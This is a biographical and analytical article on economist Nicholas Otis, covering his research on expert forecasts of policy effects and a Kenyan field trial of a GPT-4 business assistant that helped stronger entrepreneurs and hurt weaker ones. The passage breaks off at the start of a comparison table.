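# Nicholas Otis: economist of forecasting, policy choice and generative AI

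## Education, research training and career

Nicholas Otis is a development and behavioural economist who trained at the University of California, Berkeley. Development economists study poverty and growth in poorer countries, and behavioural economists study how people make decisions, including how they depart from textbook rationality. Otis combines the two in field experiments, which test programmes on people in their ordinary lives rather than in a laboratory. In early papers, Otis studied whether people can predict which policies will work before anyone has tried them. Since about 2023, Otis has mainly studied generative AI, particularly who gains from it. The largest project gave several hundred Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business adviser built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

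### From philosophy to fieldwork in Kenya

Most of what is public about Otis's early career comes from a 2021 interview, *Graduate Student Nicholas Otis Interviewed by Chazel Hakim*. Otis earned an undergraduate degree and then a master's at McGill University in Canada. Otis had expected to major in philosophy because of an interest in applied moral philosophy, but had trouble seeing how the courses would lead to practical questions.

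Otis came to economics through 1997 work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that connected two meanings of "utility". The utilitarian philosophers from whom economists borrowed the word used it to mean pleasure and pain as a person feels them, while modern economists mostly use it for a number that summarises a person's choices. Otis then took a few economics courses, liked how rigorous and applied they were and how much weight economists put on causation, and was "basically sold on it".

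After McGill, Otis became a research assistant to Johannes Haushofer, an economist then at Princeton University. Haushofer ran several projects in Kenya, including a study of unconditional cash transfers to poor households. The study found that the transfers affected recipients' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone measured in their saliva. Otis read about this, thought it was "pretty cool" and applied for a job. Part of the job was statistical analysis. The rest was practical work while living in Kenya, which Otis described to Hakim as a happy coincidence.

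A side project from that time set the direction of his work for the next several years. The researchers gave people in Kenya a few dollars each and varied the explanation that came with the money. Some recipients heard that they qualified for welfare because of their low income, others that the donors believed in their power to choose their own direction in life, and others that they could use the money to help their community. When the team talked to people similar to the future recipients while preparing the experiment, those people had firm opinions about which explanation would work. Otis began to wonder whether such opinions contained usable information. If they did, anyone choosing a policy without good evidence could collect them first.

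### Doctoral study at Berkeley

Otis chose Berkeley mainly for its people, who included strong groups in development and behavioural economics. Otis had also never spent much time in California.

It is unclear which doctoral programme Otis was in at UC Berkeley. Hakim introduced Otis in 2021 as a graduate student in health economics. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who hosted Otis's talk *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, introduced Otis as an economics PhD student. Otis then said only "a PhD student at UC Berkeley". By February 2024 Otis was affiliated with Berkeley Haas, the university's business school, according to a draft of the Kenya study by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. An undated Innovation Growth Lab profile, *Nicholas Otis*, also lists Otis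 as a "PhD candidate" at Haas.

These labels have different meanings. The Haas doctorate is a degree in business administration with six fields of study, and according to UC Berkeley's *Business Administration*, a programme guide for 2022–23, it takes only 14 to 16 new students a year. All the evidence fits either a move between programmes after the 2021 interview or a single enrolment that interviewers and hosts described loosely; Otis himself spoke to Hakim about Berkeley's "economics and economics-adjacent programs". Deciding between these explanations would require a dissertation record or a dated CV. Haas is the safest description for the later years, because Otis's own papers use it.

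Much of Otis's earlier work was on forecasting. Stefano DellaVigna, an economist at Berkeley, had worked with Devin Pope on a large online experiment in which outsiders predicted the results with some success, and Otis credits that study with inspiring much of the work that followed. Otis also helped develop the Social Science Prediction Platform with DellaVigna, the University of Toronto economist Eva Vivalt and others. Researchers can use the website to collect forecasts of their own results before they come in.

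By 2021 Otis was also interested in how people come up with policies, a subject Otis thought economists knew very little about. Forecasts can help to choose among policies, but somebody has to think of the policies first. One plan was to pay people to write text messages that would persuade Kenyans to take a quiz about COVID-19 misconceptions. The experiment would test whether payment led to more effective messages, and whether the writers achieved this by making the messages more unpleasant to receive, for instance by warning readers not to let their community down. Otis mentioned logistical obstacles, and it is unclear what became of the project. The question of how people come up with options carried over into the work on AI, since a chatbot can easily supply options but the person who consults it still has to pick one.

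### The AI work: co-authors and prizes

Otis ran the Kenya experiment with four co-authors. Solène Delecourt, an assistant professor at Haas, studies why women's businesses earn less than men's and has done fieldwork on this in Kenya and India. Rembrand Koning is an associate professor at Harvard Business School, where he co-founded the Tech for All laboratory. Rowan Clarke and Otis were both doctoral students, Clarke at Harvard Business School. David Holtz specialises in experiments on online platforms such as Airbnb, and was at Haas from 2021 and has been at Columbia Business School since July 2025, according to a curriculum vitae from August (Holtz, 2026). Otis, Delecourt and Koning also wrote the later paper on the gender gap in AI use, with Katelyn Cranney.

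Innovation Growth Lab credits Otis's dissertation with four distinctions, all from 2024:

- runner-up in the Best Dissertation Proposal Competition of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, and its journal *Organization Science*
- winner of the Wharton People Analytics White Paper Competition
- second place in the Strategic Management Society's competition for the best paper at its annual conference
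- a Best Paper Prize at the Academy of Management, the main association of management scholars

Only the runner-up place was for the dissertation proposal itself. Holtz lists the other three honours under the Kenya paper, so its five authors share them. He records the Strategic Management Society honour as a nomination rather than a second place, but both can be true, since a paper has to be nominated before it can come second.

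### OpenAI and the present role

*Management Science* published the Kenya paper in July 2026 under the title *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Otis and Holtz were then both paid contractors at OpenAI. The authors disclosed this and stated that it was unrelated to the study's design, conduct and findings.

OpenAI makes the model that the experiment tested, which gives readers some reason to care about the conflict of interest. The dates make it seem less serious, though. A draft describing the trial and its 640 entrepreneurs was circulating in February 2024, and Holtz's post at OpenAI began only in 2025. The start date of Otis's contract and the work it covers are not public. The results were also unfavorable to OpenAI, since the trial did not show an average benefit and the businesses that had been doing badly did worse with the assistant.

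It is uncertain whether Otis has finished the doctorate. The author notes to *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, a 2026 article from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, still list Otis as a "PhD candidate" at Haas. The online appendix to the published paper gives Otis's affiliation as Berkeley Haas, and a Columbia Business School article about the study, published after Holtz arrived there, places Otis at the University of California, Berkeley. This is weak evidence of student status in late 2026, because institutions often copy author notes from older ones and an affiliation on a journal article can reflect where the author did the work.

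It is equally unclear whether the OpenAI contract continues. Otis is not on OpenAI's published list of economic research collaborators, which includes visiting graduate students. That is weak evidence that the contract has ended, because the list also omits Holtz, who in August 2026 still reported a paid part-time position as a visiting researcher at the company.

### How to read a field experiment

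Nearly everything Otis has published relies on randomised controlled trials, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose a charity wants to know whether bookkeeping tips sent by text message help market traders. It recruits 200 stallholders and randomly assigns 100 to receive the tips for three months (the treatment group) and 100 to receive nothing (the control group). If the charity had let traders sign up for the tips themselves, the keenest would probably have done so, and they might have earned more anyway. With random assignment, the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. The analysis keeps everyone assigned the tips in the treatment group, including people who never open a message, because dropping them would bring back self-selection.

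After three months, the traders with tips earn an average of $106 a week and those without earn $100, so the estimated treatment effect, the difference the tips made, is $6 a week. This is an average over a hundred people, some of whom may have gained much more and some of whom may have lost. A trial of this kind cannot show the effect on a particular trader, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the tips.

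Whether $6 is a lot depends partly on how much traders' earnings differ anyway. The standard deviation (s.d.) measures this spread. If it is $40 here, and earnings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the traders in the control group earn between $60 and $140. Dividing the effect by the spread gives 6/40, or 0.15 s.d. Economists like this unit because it lets them put effects on profits, stress and school attendance on one scale. A drawback is that the same $6 would count as 0.3 s.d. among traders whose earnings varied half as much.

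The lottery may also have put a few more of the naturally successful traders into one group. A confidence interval shows how far this kind of luck could have moved the estimate. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of $40, the 95% interval runs from about −$5 to $17. If the charity repeated the whole trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Because this interval includes zero, the charity cannot rule out that the tips do nothing, and statisticians would say that it has failed to reject the null hypothesis. But it has not shown that the tips are useless, because a gain of $15 a week would also fit the data. With 1,600 traders and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between $2 and $10, and the charity could be fairly confident of some benefit.

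The charity might also ask whether the tips helped some traders more than others. Suppose it splits the sample in half by earnings before the trial, and finds a gain of $14 among the stronger traders and a loss of $2 among the weaker ones. The average is still $6, but the advice to give is now quite different. This comparison is much less certain than the overall result. Each half contains only half the people, and the gap between the two effects includes the noise in both, so its confidence interval is roughly twice as wide. To measure the gap as precisely as the average, the charity would need about four times as many traders. The Kenya paper depends on such a comparison. It reports an effect for initially weak businesses that is over 0.20 s.d. lower than for strong ones, which among the invented traders would be a gap of more than $8 a week.

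Another mistake, which a larger sample would not fix, is to measure profits, sales, opening hours, savings and many other outcomes, then publicise whichever looks best. If the tips had no effect and the charity checked twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is about 64%. Pre-registration guards against this. Before seeing any results, the researchers publish what they will measure and how they will analyse it, for example weekly profit after three months among all 200 traders. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell a planned test from a pattern noticed later.

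Otis's forecasting research also uses pre-registration, because a prediction is fair only if the question is fixed before the answer exists. Otis told Hakim that the forecasting project in Kenya used outcomes that the original experimenters had already registered. The forecasters made their predictions before anyone, including the scientists running the trials, knew the results.

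## Can people predict which policies will work?

An aid organisation that cannot afford a large trial can run a small pilot or ask people what they expect to happen. Otis first compared these methods in the Nairobi study of cash and messages that had started his interest in forecasting. He led the work with Catherine Thomas, then a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford. In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020), Thomas, Otis and colleagues tested the messages on recipients and then checked whether local people could have predicted the result.

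### Cash and messages in Nairobi

Over ten days in July 2017, field staff interviewed 565 residents of Kibera and Kawangware, two of Kenya's largest informal settlements. Each person received 400 Kenyan shillings by mobile phone, about two days' wages according to Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020). Survey software chose at random which of three messages came with the money. The wording is in the study's public registration, *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017). The poverty message, which 189 people heard, called the money "financial assistance" to help them make ends meet. Another 174 heard an empowerment message about personal goals, and 202 heard one about family and community.

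Participants then chose two short videos from six. Four were entertainment, including comedy and football highlights, and two taught business skills. Both empowerment messages raised people's confidence in their own abilities and their expectations of moving up in society. Only the community message led significantly more people to choose the business videos, and only that message reduced the stigma they felt about receiving aid. In a separate online survey of 1,400 potential donors, the wording did not affect how much they were willing to give.

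These results warrant caution. The team uploaded its analysis plan more than three weeks after data collection ended, so the plan protects against selective reporting only if nobody had explored the data by then. Thomas and colleagues' abstract also leaves out two of the registered primary outcomes, a savings decision and recipients' willingness to record the message for others. Finally, choosing a four-minute video is very different from building a business.

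The researchers asked recipients to predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills. These forecasts ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments or participants' own evaluations did. Otis later made a stronger claim to Hakim, that asking 25 people produced a better estimate of the causal effect than a pilot with a little over 100. That claim is about the size of the messages' effects, which is harder to predict than their order, whereas the abstract supports a claim about the order.

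The summary is still believable, mainly because a pilot of that size is so noisy. If 105 people are split evenly across three messages, with 35 hearing each, the estimated difference between any two messages has a standard error of √(2/35), or 0.24 s.d. If one message is truly better by 0.2 s.d., the worse one will look better in the pilot about 20% of the time. Always guessing "no difference" would give a smaller average squared error than the pilot whenever the true difference was below 0.24 s.d. It is therefore useful to know that forecasters can beat such a pilot, but doing so is fairly easy. The forecasters also ranked only three messages, which have just six possible orders, for one outcome in one city.

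### How the question changes the answer

If organisations are going to use forecasts, they need to know whether the format of the survey affects what people predict. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 forecasts from 106 people, most of them academics and other researchers. This was more than the 80 people DellaVigna and colleagues had set as their minimum. The forecasts concerned three trials whose results nobody knew yet: home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, training for teachers of entrepreneurship in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and nutrition support in Burkina Faso. The researchers randomly varied four features of the survey:

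- whether an example before the questions used an effect of 0.1 or 0.3 s.d.
- whether people answered in standard deviations or in ordinary units, such as the percentage of households tested
- whether they typed a number or moved a slider
- whether the slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 s.d. or from −1 to 1 s.d.

Only the slider's width detectably changed the average prediction. People with the narrow slider predicted an average effect of 0.12 s.d., compared with 0.21 s.d. for those with the wide one. Only one person with the narrow slider chose its maximum, so the lower average was not simply the result of cutting off high answers. People may have taken the range as a hint about which effects were plausible, or the end points may have pulled their answers outwards without their noticing.

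DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for similar projects. This is reasonable for limiting random error. Individual forecasts for the Mozambique trial had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the average of 15 forecasts would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. But widening the slider also moved the average forecast by about 0.09, and recruiting more people would not reduce that effect because they would all see the same slider.

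The paper's appendix gives some reason to think that the slider's width shifts forecasts for some policies more than others, which could change which policy people expect to work best. For food consumption in Burkina Faso, people with the narrow slider expected cash alone to do slightly better than cash plus an asset (0.15 against 0.12 s.d.), while people with the wide slider expected the opposite (0.22 against 0.26). These gaps are small and could be due to chance, but they would be enough to reverse a choice based on average forecasts.

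### The prediction platform and null results

DellaVigna and colleagues ran the survey to prepare for the Social Science Prediction Platform. DellaVigna and Vivalt lead the project, according to *Forecasting Social Science Results*, a page from BITSS, the Berkeley research-transparency initiative that supports it. The Sloan Foundation (2019) gave $405,322 for the platform, with DellaVigna as the investigator. Otis's clearest documented contribution is the survey experiment.

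The Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts, lets researchers follow the same forecaster across studies, and coordinates requests so that experts do not tire of answering them. It reached 100 projects in January 2025, with over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, according to its *Newsletters*. Later that year the Sloan Foundation (2025) awarded Vivalt $500,000 to expand it.

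One argument for collecting forecasts is that they can show when a null result, a finding of no detectable effect, is informative. Journals publish null results less often, even when the study is rigorous and the question important. DellaVigna and colleagues propose comparing a result with the average expert forecast rather than with zero. In the Mozambique case, 73 forecasters expected an average effect of 0.23 s.d. (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27). If the trial then produced a precise estimate near zero, an editor could see that informed people had been wrong and that the result was new information.

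This works only for precise nulls. A trial with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 s.d. would be consistent with both the experts' forecasts and a forecast of no effect. Forecasters' optimism is a bigger problem, because it would make almost every null look surprising. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were too optimistic about a programme even after hearing that a pilot had found no effect. An editor using forecasts this way would want to know how much forecasters usually overestimate effects, which a platform with many finished studies can measure.

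### "Forecasting in the Field"

The study by DellaVigna and Pope that inspired Otis was a tightly controlled online experiment. Around 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, repeatedly pressed the A and B keys for several minutes. The researchers gave different groups different reasons to try hard. People similar to the workers then predicted how well each reason would work, and their average predictions ranked the reasons well. Otis wanted to see whether this would hold for field experiments in Kenya, where programmes are more complicated and much more can go wrong.

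GiveWell (2018), a charity evaluator, gave Otis $10,000 towards the project when he was, by its account, a first-year PhD student in health economics. It hoped for a quick way to get outside opinions on the many difficult judgements in its cost-effectiveness estimates. Otis already had about $20,000 from the Harvard Weiss Fund. The Russell Sage Foundation awarded a further $2,600 (*Harnessing the Wisdom of the Crowd to Predict General Equilibrium Effects*, 2018).

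The resulting working paper, "Forecasting in the Field", covered three Kenyan projects. One measured how cash transfers affect a whole local economy, including people who receive nothing. The second compared cash with psychotherapy, and the third compared it with a programme on aspirations and goal-setting. Otis collected forecasts from academics and from people similar to the recipients. He described this design to Hakim in 2021 but gave no accuracy figures. The next paper used more trials and only academic forecasters.

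### "Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds"

In this paper Otis asked how often experts can tell which of two policies will have the larger effect, and how much combining their forecasts helps. The data consist of 9,295 forecasts by 863 academic experts about seven large randomised trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, according to the abstract on The Living Library. Most of the experts were economics faculty and PhD students, and each trial had its own group of experts. The policies ranged from psychotherapy and wage subsidies to short messages about masks. The trials gave 161 policy comparisons, each between two policies on one outcome.

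The experts never ranked policies directly. Each one predicted the effect of each policy relative to the control group, and Otis used these numbers to simulate crowds of different sizes:

1. Draw *c* experts at random from the trial's pool, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Average their forecasts for each of the two policies.
3. Count the crowd as correct if the policy with the higher average forecast also had the larger measured effect.
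4. Repeat this thousands of times and record the percentage of correct crowds.

The table gives the results, with each of the seven trials counting equally in the pooled figures. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Crowd size | All comparisons | Policies that differ at the 10% significance level | Swedish example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | – | 55% |
| 10 | 82–83% | 88% | 95% |
| 30 | 86% | 92% | nearly 100% |

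A Swedish trial tested ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. A payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points. Information about the vaccine's safety and efficacy raised it by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Otis used forecasts from 52 experts. Only 55% of individual experts expected the payment to do better than the information, but crowds of ten chose the payment 95% of the time.

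That jump is surprisingly large, as a calculation that Otis did not present shows. The calculation uses each expert's forecast for the payment minus their forecast for information. If these gaps followed a bell curve and 55% of them were above zero, their mean would be 0.126 standard deviations above zero. Averaging the gaps of ten experts divides their standard deviation by √10, so the mean would be 0.40 of the new standard deviations above zero. A crowd of ten would then be right only about 65% of the time. For it to be right 95% of the time, about 70% of individuals would have to be right.

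So the forecasts cannot have followed a bell curve with no ties. They may have been skewed. If 55% of experts thought the payment was better by 3 points and 45% thought information was better by 1 point, a crowd of ten would be right about 97% of the time, because the experts who favoured the payment expected a bigger difference. Ties could also explain much of the crowds' advantage, since an expert who gives both policies the same number does not count as correct. If 55% favoured the payment, 15% favoured information by the same margin and 30% saw no difference, crowds of ten would be right about 93% of the time.

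If skew explains the success, then averaging works because it uses the size of each forecast. A majority vote among ten experts, each with a 55% chance of being right and with ties settled by a coin toss, would succeed only about 62% of the time. Anyone copying the method would therefore do better to ask for numbers rather than votes, and to take care over details such as the slider, which change the numbers.

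### How far the crowd result can be trusted

When Otis presented the paper, an audience member asked whether drawing repeatedly from the same 52 people would automatically make crowds look good. Otis said it would not, because the average of a simulated crowd approaches the average of the full pool as the crowd grows, and if the pool is wrong about a comparison, accuracy falls towards zero. This is correct, and it helps explain the pooled result. A crowd of 30 will agree with the pool on most comparisons, so the 86% is roughly the share of comparisons the pool got right. Adding more experts of the same kind would do little to improve accuracy on the rest.

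However, resampling cannot show what a different group of experts would have predicted. The near-perfect score for crowds of 30 in Sweden comes from a single pool of experts that happened to favour the payment. The better evidence for crowds is that they beat individuals in all seven trials, each with separate experts. Individuals' predictions were close to chance for messages about mask-wearing in the United States and much more accurate for cash against psychotherapy in Kenya. *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* reports that cash in the Kenyan trial raised consumption, assets and psychological well-being after a year, while the therapy had no measurable effect on any of them.

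Another listener pointed out that the comparisons overlap. Ten policies produce 45 pairs, and each policy appears in nine of them, so one badly misjudged policy can cause nine errors. Otis said he had ignored this correlation. The 86% still describes these trials, but the 161 comparisons contain much less information than 161 independent tests would, and confidence intervals that treat them as independent are likely too narrow. For predicting how crowds would do on a new trial, the relevant sample size is closer to seven.

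The measured effects are also uncertain, so some policies will have come out ahead in a trial by luck. Otis argued that this makes the results a lower bound on accuracy, and accuracy rises to 92% among policies whose effects differ by a statistically significant amount. But those effects also tend to be further apart, which makes the policies easier to rank. A policymaker choosing in advance cannot know which differences will be significant, so 86% is the better guide to practice.

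The paper seems to have remained a working paper, with no journal version so far.

### Evidence since then

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides the most useful check on Otis's results. It analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. This fits Otis's findings well, since people can exaggerate every effect and still rank the policies correctly. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, although expertise in the particular field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so giving their answers extra weight would be a mistake.

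Small crowds also seem to be enough for forecasting growth and inflation. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* finds that five to ten professional forecasters capture most of the gains from combining forecasts. Otis's curve flattens at a similar size, rising only three or four percentage points between 10 and 30 experts.

Language models can now make such forecasts too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies and compared their predictions with results released after the models' knowledge cut-off dates. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast would have given a median error of 0.082. The model also gave wider ranges for effects that were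 harder to predict.

Vivalt scored forecasts of effect sizes rather than choices between policies, so her figures cannot be compared with Otis's 86%. An error of 0.05 s.d. could easily reverse the order of two similar policies, though it would rarely matter if one were much better. Still, a model can forecast the effects of hundreds of options in the time it takes to recruit ten economists, which makes it much easier to follow Otis's original proposal of using forecasts to decide what to test.

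Otis hoped to use his text-message experiment to study where policy options come from, a question that better forecasts would not answer. If all the options are weak, even perfect forecasts can only identify the best of them. Text messages appealed to him because researchers can test hundreds or thousands of them cheaply. He told Hakim that paying the writers might crowd out the creativity that good messages need. He also suggested that if paid writers succeeded by making messages more unpleasant, their contracts might have to reward them for limiting the unpleasantness as well as for persuading recipients.

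## The Kenya experiment with an AI business assistant

In 2023 Otis and four co-authors began testing whether a chatbot could give useful advice to small businesses in Kenya. Training and mentoring can help such firms, but most programmes cost hundreds of dollars per participant, while the chatbot cost a few dollars. Otis is the study's lead and corresponding author. The team first released the results as a Harvard Business School working paper in December 2023, and both the estimates and the explanation changed before publication in 2026.

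### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited business owners from May 2023 through Facebook advertisements, with help from the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation. The advertisements did not mention AI, so they did not specifically attract people who wanted an AI tool. Applicants had to own a business, pass basic attention checks and complete three surveys over the next three months, which removed many people who would have dropped out later.

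The 640 entrepreneurs who remained were 26 years old on average. About two thirds were men, just over half had finished college, and 61% had been running their oldest business for a year or less. Many sold food or clothes, and others raised poultry or ran internet cafés. They earned an average profit of 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $120.

The researchers registered their analysis plan in August 2023. They randomly assigned 322 people to the AI assistant and 318 to a control group, balancing the groups by gender and earlier business performance. The control group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Few people read such guides, and almost nobody in the trial mentioned them afterwards. The guides served as a placebo, since both groups had received something and had a similar reason to please the researchers. The researchers ran four more surveys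 between September and early November, and 97% of participants completed all of them.

To build the assistant, the team connected GPT-4 to WhatsApp and spent several months writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages. They did not retrain the model. In the prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, they instructed GPT-4 to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, to avoid jargon and costly solutions, and to discuss only business. Someone who asked about raising money might therefore hear about a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital.

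The prompt also instructed the model to answer each question with three to five strategies, and users could type a number to learn more about one of them. A short introduction first warned participants that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to describe their business in detail. In total, 281 people sent the assistant at least one message. The median user sent eight or nine messages and received about 15 pieces of advice, far more than a small shop could carry out in two months.

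### Measuring business performance

In every survey, the owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. Any one of these figures is noisy, so the researchers combined all four into an index. They first capped each figure at the 99th percentile, then subtracted the control group's average and divided by the control group's standard deviation. Monthly profit in the control group, for example, averaged 25,699 shillings with a standard deviation of 27,924, so an owner who earned 40,000 shillings would score about 0.5 on that part of the index. The researchers pooled the four later surveys and adjusted for each business's performance before the trial.

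The researchers had also planned to compare businesses above and below the median of earlier performance. The table gives the published results.

| Group | Effect of the assistant | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No detectable effect | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| High performers | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between low and high performers | Over 0.20 s.d. | 0.01 | 0.02 |

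A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the assistant made no difference. The corrected p-values adjust for the number of tests. The team had also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with everyone else, but neither comparison showed a clear difference.

### How strong the results are

The results do not rule out a modest average benefit. In their mid-2024 version, Otis and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. In the February 2024 draft, they put this estimate at about 3% to 4% of revenue and profit, and noted that in-person training raises profits by about 10%. The trial was too small to detect an average gain of 3% or 4%.

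The harm to low performers is better established than the benefit to high performers, though the estimated benefit is larger. In the mid-2024 version, the estimate for low performers was −0.09 s.d., with an interval from −0.15 to −0.03. For high performers it was 0.19 s.d., with an interval from −0.02 to 0.38. The estimate for high performers is much less precise because larger businesses have more variable earnings. That estimate also makes up about two thirds of the gap between the groups, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

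The raw figures in the appendix also suggest that the assistant widened the differences in performance between businesses. Before the trial, the standard deviation of monthly revenue was 7% higher in the AI group than in the control group. Afterwards it was 32% higher, although average revenue differed much less between the groups. A few very successful businesses could have caused this increase, so the evidence is only modest.

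The estimated gap shrank across versions of the paper. It was 0.27 s.d. in both 2024 drafts, nearly 0.25 in a later preprint by Otis and colleagues, and "over 0.20" in the published paper. An SIE Workshop abstract, apparently of an earlier draft, reported a gain of over 20% for high performers. The trial was the same each time, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its exact size.

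The results also depend on the choice of scale. The registered plan listed four versions of the index, two in ordinary shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm. The paper focuses on shillings, and the logarithmic versions gave the weakest results. There is a good reason to focus on shillings. On the logarithmic scale, a business that reports zero can fall more than five standard deviations below the average, so a few zeros can dominate the analysis. Still, the headline finding would be more convincing if it were equally clear on every planned scale.

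### The first explanation: harder questions

In February 2024 Otis and colleagues thought low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They scored each question using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A question got a high score if its embedding was closer to that of a description of a business in serious trouble than to that of a business with few problems. One of the highest-scoring questions came from a shoe shop owner facing bankruptcy because of low demand, and one of the lowest came from the owner of a successful cereals shop who wanted to expand.

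The evidence for this explanation was weak. In a comparison of entrepreneurs, the groups' scores differed by 0.22 s.d. (p = 0.10). The measure was also partly circular, because people with struggling businesses tend to describe struggling businesses. Also, a hard question explains why advice might fail to help, but not why a business would do worse with the advice than without it.

By mid-2024 the authors had abandoned this explanation. They now found that both groups asked similar numbers of questions about similar topics and received similar answers. In one test, they trained a statistical model to predict whether a person was a low or high performer from the embeddings of their questions. It was right 49% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 52% of the time. It did no better with the assistant's answers. These results make large differences unlikely,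 but a model trained on a few hundred people could easily miss smaller ones, including the one in the February draft.

### The second explanation: choosing among suggestions

The published paper attributes the gap to which suggestions entrepreneurs carried out. In the later surveys, entrepreneurs described in their own words what they had changed about their businesses, and the authors searched these descriptions for keywords. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this by 12 percentage points. Access had no clear effect on how often high performers mentioned them. High performers with the assistant were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the AI, and they used more words that were rare in the other descriptions, such as "detergent" and "headphones".

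A price cut can hurt a business. Suppose a trader buys bags of flour for 80 shillings and sells them for 100. A 10% discount halves the profit on each bag from 20 shillings to 10, so the trader has to sell twice as many bags to earn the same profit. That is unlikely if competitors cut their prices too. By contrast, one owner in the trial introduced a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé. These ideas depend on knowing what local customers would pay for.

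Two full conversations in the appendix illustrate the explanation. A milk seller with a below-median business asked what else to sell, and chose other dairy products from the assistant's list. The seller later reported that reliable suppliers were hard to find and customers did not like the new products. After the seller gave up on yoghurt, the assistant suggested making cheese. The above-median owner of a fast-food restaurant near a minibus terminus challenged the assistant's advice, pointing out that a more distinctive menu would raise prices for customers on low incomes and that feedback from passengers passing through might be unreliable. The authors chose these conversations as examples, so they do not test the theory.

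According to the appendix, however, 55% of high performers in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of low performers who had the assistant. So the assistant raised low performers only to about the rate that successful businesses had already reached without it. Discounts and advertising cannot be bad for business in general. They may have been wrong for the low performers, or those firms may have carried them out badly, but the keyword analysis cannot show which.

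The authors rightly call this analysis exploratory. They noticed the patterns by reading descriptions their embedding method had selected, then tested them on the same descriptions. The trial randomised access to the assistant but not which suggestions people followed, so it cannot show that price cuts caused the losses. The team had also registered seven possible mechanisms in advance, including better management practices and more innovation, but found no consistent pattern across them. Time management came closest, but its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.30 after correction.

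Poor choices are still the more plausible of the two explanations because they can account for actual harm. The trial's evidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently is much stronger than its evidence for any explanation of the difference.

### Limits of the trial

Owners reported all the revenue and profit figures themselves. Those who received the free assistant might have exaggerated their success to please the researchers, but that would not explain why low performers reported doing worse. Advice about bookkeeping could also have changed how owners calculated their profits. The follow-up lasted only about two months, which may be too short for a new product to pay off or for owners to learn which advice to ignore.

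The participants were young, mostly college-educated and reachable through Facebook, so the results may not apply to older traders or those with little schooling. The model dates from March 2023, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might produce better questions about a business or less generic advice. It would still have only the information the owner gave it, so it is hard to predict how much the gap would change.

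The appendix reports that 36% of participants were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a 2026 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, instead states that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool, which cannot also be true of the same people. The appendix is more reliable because its figure comes from a table of the survey data and the February 2024 draft also reports about one third.

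In the control group, 38% already used ChatGPT weekly and could keep using it. The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding a free, tailored assistant on WhatsApp, rather than the effect of having AI versus having none.

### The ethics of a harmful result

The authors write that the unexpected harm "gave us pause", and they defend the experiment in the appendix. They mainly appeal to equipoise, meaning that informed people were uncertain which group would do better. Earlier research gave some reason to expect benefits, but nobody had tested AI advice on businesses like these. They also argue that it was better to test the assistant on a few hundred people than to let millions adopt a harmful tool or miss out on a useful one. A university ethics board approved the study, and participants could stop using the assistant at any time.

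The argument from equipoise is convincing. The freedom to stop protected people less than it might seem, because a shop owner without a control group cannot easily tell whether bad advice caused a bad month. Monitoring results by subgroup during a trial could help, but with a sample this small and only two months of follow-up, the researchers might not have detected the harm in time.

The authors also considered whether high performers had taken customers from low performers in the study. This is unlikely, since 640 businesses spread across Kenya would rarely compete with each other. But the high performers could have taken customers from businesses outside the study, in which case giving everyone the assistant would produce smaller gains than the trial suggests.

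### Why other trials found the opposite

In most earlier trials, AI helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them and adds an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. The table compares three of these trials with the Kenyan one.

| Participants | Task | Effect on weaker group | Effect on stronger group |
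|---|---|---|---|
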